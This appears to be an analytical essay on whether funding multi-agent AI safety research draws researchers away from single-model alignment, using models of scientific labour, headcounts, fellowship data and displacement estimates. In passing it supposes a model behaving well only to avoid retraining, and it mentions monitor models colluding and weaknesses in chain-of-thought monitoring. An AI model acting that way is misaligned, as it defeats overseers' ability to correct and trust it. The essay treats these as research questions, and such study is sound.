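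Prizes work less well if a method achieves little until several people use it. Kitcher's second formula describes such a method. With the same 20 chemists, suppose either method reaches its best chance of success with eight people, but the first few achieve very little. If everyone uses X-rays, each has a 2.5% chance of the prize. One who switches to building models alone has a 1.3% chance, and two who switch together have 2.3% each, so nobody switches unless at least three do so together. Three would have a 3.2% chance each. Others would then gain by joining them, until 13 chemists use X-rays and 7 build models. The chance of finding the structure would rise from 50% to 79%.

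Kitcher's solution is a laboratory director who can take a whole group along. A funder can similarly pay for a group instead of scattered individuals. For example, the Cooperative AI Foundation gave $500,000 to establish Vincent Conitzer's Carnegie Mellon University laboratory, which studies the game theory and decision theory behind cooperation between advanced agents. If multi-agent safety needs a critical mass of researchers, early grants may be worth making even if they look like poor value per person.

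The chemists in Kitcher's model know how likely each method is to succeed and how many colleagues are using it, which real researchers can only guess. Weisberg and Muldoon criticised this model and a later one by Strevens, arguing that slightly weakening two key assumptions changes how the models behave, as the University of Pennsylvania's *Division of Cognitive Labor* summarises. In *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, Viola (2015) doubts that scientists will distribute themselves well without help from institutions, and says that moving them from one method to another is hard in practice. Viola therefore puts more weight on planning how scientists are trained and recruited. Kitcher also mentions the difficulty of retraining when the choice is between whole fields.

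Single-model alignment and multi-agent safety also differ from Kitcher's two methods because they aren't rival routes to one answer. If a good outcome requires both fields to succeed, its chance is the product of their chances of success, which is zero if either field has no researchers. That strengthens the case for having some people in each, though it doesn't settle how many. But if multi-agent problems mostly disappear once each model is aligned, as some of Critch's critics suspected, moving even the first few researchers to multi-agent safety may lower the chance of a good outcome.

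### Supervisors, reviewers and machines

Counting only the recruits can miss more serious losses. Of the ten recruits in the earlier example, two would have worked on alignment. If one of those two would have supervised four alignment juniors whom nobody else has time for, alignment loses six people's work instead of two. The supervisor will guide some of the other nine recruits in the new job, but the formula already counts those recruits' work. The break-even ratio against leaving the money unspent therefore rises from 0.29 to 0.6/0.7, or 0.86. If the four juniors find another supervisor, it goes back to 0.29.

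A funder could avoid some of this by paying for supervisors who don't come from alignment. An economics professor can supervise a thesis on auctions between AI agents, provided someone else helps with the software. The Cooperative AI Foundation has partnered with MATS to support early-career researchers. Alignment loses a place if MATS gives those researchers a mentor who would otherwise have taken on an alignment fellow, but not if the money brings in an extra mentor. A funder could also pay for research managers, who according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* are particularly hard to find but don't need to be outstanding researchers themselves.

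According to MATS Research, the people who turn safety research into working products at a frontier lab mostly come from its existing engineering staff, because they already know the company's systems. A lab that moves a product engineer to work on monitoring teams of AI agents may take no one from alignment research, but it has to give up some product work, which may be why it hesitates.

Reviewers are scarce too. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* estimates that only a few dozen people worldwide work on AI safety grantmaking, and says they can't keep up with what the field needs. If two reviewers each spend two hours on every application, 800 applications take 3,200 hours, or about two years of full-time work for one person. A new call for multi-agent proposals can therefore delay alignment grants even if it takes no money or researchers from alignment. Game theorists could judge many of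 the theoretical proposals, which would leave experienced grantmakers more time for the rest.

One field's use of computing power reduces another's only when both draw on a fixed supply. A university that buys queries at the listed price takes none from an alignment group elsewhere, unless the provider runs short. Inside a lab, however, a safety team may have a fixed allowance. If a four-agent run uses four times as much computing power as a single-agent run, an allowance that is enough for 400 single-agent runs is enough for only 100 four-agent runs. Four-agent runs often use even more than that, because the agents also have to read one another's messages.

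Labs also give outsiders a roughly fixed amount of access to unreleased models. If a lab can host six outside evaluators and two of them study teams of agents, four places remain for everything else. The lab could host more, but its own staff have to answer the evaluators' questions and decide what they may publish. Evaluators can reduce the conflict by collecting evidence for both fields at once, since the record of an agent team shows the behavior of each agent as well as the group.

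### When AI does much of the research

AI agents now do work that funders used to pay junior researchers for. When MATS Research interviewed organisations in late 2025, some teams at frontier labs were already moving towards agents that built whole software features alone, and models have become much more capable since. Senior engineers got more out of these tools than juniors did, because they noticed when the agents' code was badly designed. Juniors often accepted such code, and someone later had to rewrite it. The organisations expected to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years, and to put more value on judgement about which questions are worth asking.

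Suppose a project takes ten weeks of a junior researcher's time and two weeks of a senior's. A senior who works 48 weeks a year can keep five juniors busy, and together they finish 24 projects a year. If AI does nine-tenths of the juniors' work, each project takes one junior week but still takes two senior weeks. The team then needs only one junior working half-time, but it still finishes 24 projects. If checking the AI's work raises the senior's time to three weeks per project, the total falls to 16. Output doubles to 48 only if AI also halves the senior's time per project.

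In that world, alignment loses little when a junior researcher is recruited away, but about as much as before when a senior researcher is. A funder who still counted each as one displaced researcher would misjudge the loss. If AI can also choose good questions and reliably check its own results, senior researchers' time no longer limits how much research gets done. The main limits would then probably be computing power, access to models, and the time of whoever has to decide whether to trust the findings.

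AI may also make it easier for researchers to change topic. An economist who has never trained a model can ask an agent to build a simulated market, and an alignment researcher can ask one to check a proof about auctions. This should bring more outsiders into multi-agent safety, but also into alignment. If d falls from 0.2 to 0.1 while e rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the bar against leaving the money unspent halves to 0.14, but the bar against funding alignment stays at 1.

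Theory may speed up more than experiments, because a computer can check a proof but can't easily tell whether an invented marketplace resembles a real one. If so, the scarcest people will be those who can judge that resemblance. They include economists who know how real markets work and engineers who have run large systems of agents, and many of them have never worked on alignment.

All this is less certain than the present shortage of supervisors. MATS Research based its conclusions on impressions from interviews and hadn't formally checked how its 2024 forecasts turned out. As a cheap precaution, funders could let grant holders move money between salaries and computing costs, so that a two-year project planned around three junior programmers doesn't have to keep employing them if agents can do the programming by the second year.

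## Who enters multi-agent safety and what they would otherwise do

How much multi-agent safety takes from alignment depends on who its recruits are and what else they could have done. AI safety as a whole is still a small field. The most detailed public headcount, from September 2025, listed 68 active organisations doing technical AI safety research, with 620 full-time-equivalent staff. Its compiler searched the web for organisations and estimated their staff numbers from their websites. According to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider report, METR had 35 people in August 2026, compared with 31 on the list, so at least one estimate looks about right. But a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley put the center's technical staff at 18, compared with 10 on the list. The researcher also pointed out that the list omitted many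 Chinese groups, and academics who work on safety without calling it that.

Counting authors gives a much larger pool. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) mapped co-authorship and found 4,564 people with more than one paper on AI safety or AI ethics. They made up 22% of the authors, which implies about 20,700 authors in total, or 3.2 for every paper. Many of these people study ethics, and someone with two papers on biased hiring software may have no interest in aligning frontier models. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counted papers instead, and found that those on AI safety rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5% to 6.4% of all papers accepted at the conferences it covered.

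Most safety papers now come from outside the safety organisations. In another count, covering three leading machine learning conferences, five of the nine safety papers from 2019 had links to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. This makes displacement harder to see, because a machine learning academic with no ties to alignment might otherwise have written an alignment paper.

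The same count includes 2,328 safety papers since 2019, only 45 of them (about 2%) classed as multi-agent safety. A language model gave each paper a single topic based on its title and abstract, so it may have put a paper on attacking a team of agents under another topic. At 3.2 authors per paper, 45 papers would have about 144 authors. The 2025 headcount lists only two groups that mainly study multi-agent alignment, with 11 people in total, though it leaves out the Cooperative AI Foundation and Jakob Foerster's group at Oxford. Both counts would fit a core of a few dozen people and a wider circle of one or two hundred. Neither covers the economics and multi-agent conferences where many game theorists publish.

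Reliable figures for the number of researchers in neighbouring fields are hard to find. For multi-agent reinforcement learning, the closest available figure comes from a contest based on Melting Pot that the Cooperative AI Foundation funded in 2023, which drew 672 submissions from 117 teams. Most specialists probably didn't enter, so the field likely has at least several hundred people, although some entrants may have been students trying the subject out. Game theory and economics have no comparable figure, and the membership of an economists' association would be a poor substitute because it would include many people who have never studied mechanism design.

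### Ninety-four people and where they worked

Four public lists give some idea of who has entered the field: the 44 people who wrote the 2025 survey by Hammond and colleagues, the Cooperative AI Foundation's first 30 doctoral fellows, the 21 people named on 17 of its research grants, and the nine leaders of ARIA's seven tool-building teams. Together they name 94 people, ten of whom are on two lists.

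| Group | People | University or research institute | Frontier lab | Other organisation or company | Independent or not stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey authors, February 2025 | 44 | 26 | 7 | 8 | 3 |
| Doctoral fellows, 2025 and 2026 | 30 | 26 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Grant holders, 2021 to 2025 | 21 | 20 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Scaling Trust team leaders, 2026 | 9 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The table counts each person's first-listed employer at the time, and some have since moved. Akbir Khan had a small grant at University College London in 2023 to work on opponent shaping, and was at Anthropic by February 2025. The survey lists Matija Franklin under University College London, and later that year Franklin co-wrote *Distributional AGI Safety* at Google DeepMind. Both took their multi-agent experience from a university to a lab, though Franklin at least kept working on groups of agents.

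Few of the survey's authors listed an employer that mainly studies single models. Anthropic, Apollo Research and the safety nonprofit FAR.AI each had one author. Several of the senior authors, including Vincent Conitzer, Michael Wellman and David Parkes, had long careers in game theory and computational economics before groups of language models became a safety concern.

The fellows' earlier fields are easier to trace because the Cooperative AI Foundation published a short biography of each fellow. *Announcing the 2025 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* introduced 16 people, and *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* introduced another 14. Twelve of the 30 had worked on the safety of individual models or spent time in an alignment programme. Eight came mainly from multi-agent learning or security, five from game theory or the theory of collective decisions, and five from other fields such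 as cognitive science, statistics and human-computer interaction. Some people fit two groups, and a broader definition of alignment could raise the 12 to 15.

It is hard to tell from researchers' biographies what they would otherwise have worked on. Aashiq Muhamed, who trained in interpretability and went through MATS twice, is now looking for the internal mechanisms that drive agents to collude. Without MATS, Muhamed might have used the same skills to study deception in a single model, or might have studied collusion anyway. Alistair Letcher, whose 2018 paper on opponent shaping helped make that method stable, thinks aligning AI with humanity is less pressing than aligning the owners of AI with everyone else. Letcher's current work on extracting agents' beliefs could be mistaken for single-model alignment research, but someone with that opinion may be less likely to choose an alignment job.

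Even time at MATS is weak evidence that a fellow would otherwise have worked on single-model alignment. Five of the 12 fellows had been at MATS, and at least three of those five had worked on multi-agent problems there.

Most of the people named on grants are established academics who would have kept their jobs without the money. The grants change whom they hire. The foundation's 2021 grant to Foerster's group paid for its first postdoctoral researcher, Christian Schroeder de Witt, who was supervising two of the foundation's doctoral fellows by 2025. Nine of the 30 fellows had a supervisor who had also held one of the foundation's grants. Researchers in the field have started to train new ones, many of whom would probably have worked on groups of agents even without a fellowship.

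Some of the other grant holders had little to do with alignment before their grants. The Cooperative AI Foundation funded Sophia Hatz, who works in Uppsala University's department of peace and conflict research, to measure how well AI systems can coerce others. It also paid the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute to study how interactions between agents could affect international security. By contrast, an alignment team might well have taken on Mia Taylor's project at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies whether a model that has seen many examples of spite in its training data is more likely to become spiteful during later reinforcement learning.

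The leaders of the Scaling Trust teams look the least likely to have gone into alignment. ARIA lists projects on cryptographic infrastructure and manufacturing data, and its two theory teams approach AI through cryptography and complexity theory.

These 94 people are not a random sample. Three of the four lists come from funders of multi-agent work, and applicants to a cooperative AI fellowship have a reason to emphasize their interest in cooperation. The lists also leave out most of the postdoctoral researchers and engineers hired by grant holders, as well as the lab staff who ran experiments such as Anthropic's. The work of these missing people may have changed the most.

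### How people get in

The doctoral fellowship has become harder to win, accepting 9% of 177 applicants in 2025 and 6% of 240 in 2026. In both years, reviewers considered applicants' academic records, their commitment to multi-agent problems and the likely impact of their research.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's PhD fellowship has also become less likely to change anyone's career. In 2026 the highest-ranked applicants could get up to $40,000 a year towards living costs for up to three years. The *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027*, open for applications until 20 December 2026, offers $7,000 a year for conferences and computing, $600 for wellbeing and productivity, and small equipment grants, but no tuition or living stipend. A student with no other funding can't start a doctorate on that, so the fellowship will mostly go to people who were going to be researchers anyway. It might still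 affect their choice of topic, because the money for conferences and computing could persuade a student who is undecided between a project on one model and a project on several to choose the second.

The foundation generally won't consider work on aligning one agent with one human. It also gives low priority to settings where all the agents share an objective, because it believes the worst cooperation failures happen between agents with different objectives. A proposal like the sepsis experiment would probably score poorly. These priorities steer fellows towards multi-principal problems, where their work overlaps least with what the labs do for their own products.

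MATS pairs junior researchers with experienced mentors, whose interests strongly influence whether a fellow studies one model or many. Jennifer Nzambi, a 2026 doctoral fellow, worked with Victoria Krakovna on weaknesses in chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. At MATS, Nzambi studied how teams of agents coordinate, working with Samuel Albanie. MATS reports that 80% of its pre-2025 participants went on to work in AI safety. A fellow who chooses a multi-agent mentor there is therefore much more likely than an economist to be someone who would otherwise work on alignment.

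A newer programme in Cape Town gave ten people three months to research cooperative AI in early 2026. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* reports that about one applicant in 100 got in, which implies around 1,000 applicants. Fellows came from eight countries, including Sudan, Brazil and India. They received $3,000 a month and housing, according to *Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*. Their mentors included Conitzer and Joel Leibo, who already study groups of agents, so the programme probably took little supervision away from alignment. Two of the 2025 doctoral fellows also helped, one as a research manager and the other as an assistant mentor.

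A weekend hackathon is the easiest way into the field. Apart Research's *Swarm Alignment Hackathon* (2026) ran from 6 to 8 November, online and in Los Angeles, and its sign-up form lists "No prior experience" as an option for AI safety background. Teams chose from four tracks, which match the areas of the June funding call. They competed for $4,000 in prizes, with another $4,000 for those who came to Los Angeles, and selected teams could continue into Apart's fellowship. Hackathon organisers can judge people on what they made, while doctoral admissions staff have to judge them before they start. Newcomers also had real data to work on, including logs of agents' activity on the web and a reconstruction of the code that OpenAI's agents used against Hugging Face.

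Spending a weekend on multi-agent safety takes no one away from alignment research. Only the few who stay could be diverted from it, and most beginners had no alignment job to give up. Many alignment fellowships accept fewer than 3% of their applicants, so one that loses a candidate to multi-agent safety has plenty of others to choose from.

Almost all these routes are for people early in their careers, although the shortage is of senior researchers. The *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (cleverhack, 2026) lists some newer openings for experienced people, such as an Anthropic residency of six weeks to six months for established technical leaders and a paid fellowship for senior security professionals. Neither is specifically about groups of agents. An established economist who wants to enter multi-agent safety still has to win a grant or get in through a personal contact.

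### Competition from alignment

Alignment funders want some of the same people. In the Alignment Project's agenda for economists, UK AISI mostly treats alignment as a game between one human and one AI system, and many of the problems are about information. The AI knows things the human doesn't, and the economist has to work out when it will reveal them. Economists have long studied advisers with interests of their own. But a developer who gets bad advice from a model can retrain it to want something different, which an employer usually can't do with an adviser. A model that knows this may behave well to avoid retraining, and the standard theory doesn't cover that case.

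Other problems on the agenda belong to both fields. Some plans for alignment use one model to monitor another, and the institute asks how to stop the two from colluding and how independent they must be for the plan to work. The answers would also help a company that runs a team of agents and wants some of them to check the rest, so neither field loses an economist who works on these questions.

The largest recent sum went to Resolution, an alignment nonprofit formerly called Sequent. Resolution says in *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* that Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, has promised it $108 million, plus $52 million that depends on its hiring progress and computing needs. The process took six weeks from the first conversation. Resolution plans to use AI to speed up research on alignment theory and to test the results in careful experiments.

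The full grant is 16 times the most that the June multi-agent call can pay out, and the guaranteed part is nearly 11 times as much. These ratios exaggerate the difference between the fields, because multi-agent work also has ARIA's programme of nearly £50 million, although much of that goes to security and cryptography. Money is also a poor guide to the number of people. Suppose, for illustration, that Resolution spends half of its $108 million on researchers who cost $400,000 a year each, and universities spend 70% of the $10 million call on researchers who cost $100,000. Resolution would fund 135 researcher-years and the call 70, so a budget nearly 11 times as large would employ only about twice as many people.

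But the $400,000 will matter to someone choosing between the two. Resolution says it pays well above what nonprofits and universities usually offer, and it is looking for theorists, who might otherwise be proving results about auctions or collusion. METR advertises jobs at up to $503,000. According to 金融界, its founder, Beth Barnes, says it can raise the money to grow to many times its size but can't find the people. A university group that trains a good theorist on a two-year multi-agent grant can't compete with either on pay. So alignment organisations currently seem more likely to take theorists and engineers from multi-agent safety than to lose them to it.

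This is a guess based on budgets and pay, since no public record shows how many people have moved in either direction. Resolution's grant could also raise the displacement rate, because it creates more alignment jobs that recruits to multi-agent safety could otherwise have taken. For example, an alignment theorist whom no one could afford to hire in 2025 may have had an offer by the end of 2026.

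### A range for each group

Nobody has measured the displacement rate for any of these groups. The ranges below are inferences from the entrants' backgrounds, the terms of each route and the competition for jobs. Better data could easily change them.

| Group of entrants | Inferred displacement rate | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers employed in single-model alignment | 60–90% | Most would have stayed, though some were already moving towards groups of agents |
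| Multi-agent reinforcement learning researchers | 10–30% | Alignment teams want their skills, but so do product teams, robotics firms and universities |
| Doctoral fellows | 10–30% | Many have alignment experience, but the fellowship changes few careers |
| Beginners from hackathons and short fellowships | 5–20% | Many would like to work on alignment, but few would have found a paid place |
| Game theorists and economists | 0–15% | Most would have stayed in their own fields, though the Alignment Project now recruits them |
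| Security, cryptography and protocol specialists | 0–10% | Their usual alternatives are in ordinary computer security |

The range of 10% to 30% for doctoral fellows comes from their biographies. The rate is 10% (3 of 30) if a quarter of the 12 fellows with clear links to alignment would otherwise have worked on it, and 30% (9 of 30) if 60% of the broader group of 15 would have. The other ranges are based on less evidence, and the one for economists is especially uncertain because alignment funders have only recently begun to recruit economists in any number.

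Suppose a funding call recruits two alignment researchers, three game theorists or economists, three multi-agent reinforcement learning researchers and two security specialists. At the low ends of the ranges, 1.5 of the ten would otherwise have worked on single-model alignment, and at the high ends, 3.35 would have. This is a displacement rate of 15% to 34%. On the earlier assumptions, multi-agent work must then be worth at least 0.93 to 1.19 times as much per researcher as alignment to be the better use of the money.

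The two alignment researchers account for more than half of the displacement in both the low and high estimates. If the funder replaces them with two more economists, the rate falls to between 3% and 19%. The project may suffer if nobody on it knows how to run experiments on language models, so the funder might prefer to keep one of the two alignment researchers to teach the others.

The best way to narrow these ranges would be to track applicants who don't get funded. The Cooperative AI Foundation turned down 226 applicants for its 2026 fellowship. If it asked them a year later what they were working on, it would learn how many had gone into single-model alignment and how many had studied groups of agents anyway, the two shares used in the break-even calculation. If 20% had gone into alignment, a survey of all 226 would have a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, compared with about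 21 for a sample of 14, the number of fellows.

Rejected applicants may have had weaker prospects than the winners, so the fairest comparison is with those who narrowly missed out. Forty such applicants would give a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, and combining several years of data would reduce it. The foundation could also ask applicants about their other plans before announcing the results, and they might answer more honestly if reviewers couldn't see their answers.

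Apart Research already asks people who sign up for its hackathons about their AI safety experience and current job, though both questions are optional. It would only need to follow up with them a year later. Grant holders could report the previous job of everyone they hire and whether the old employer filled the vacancy. If Resolution and the Alignment Project published the same information about their recruits, it would also show how many people leave multi-agent safety for alignment.
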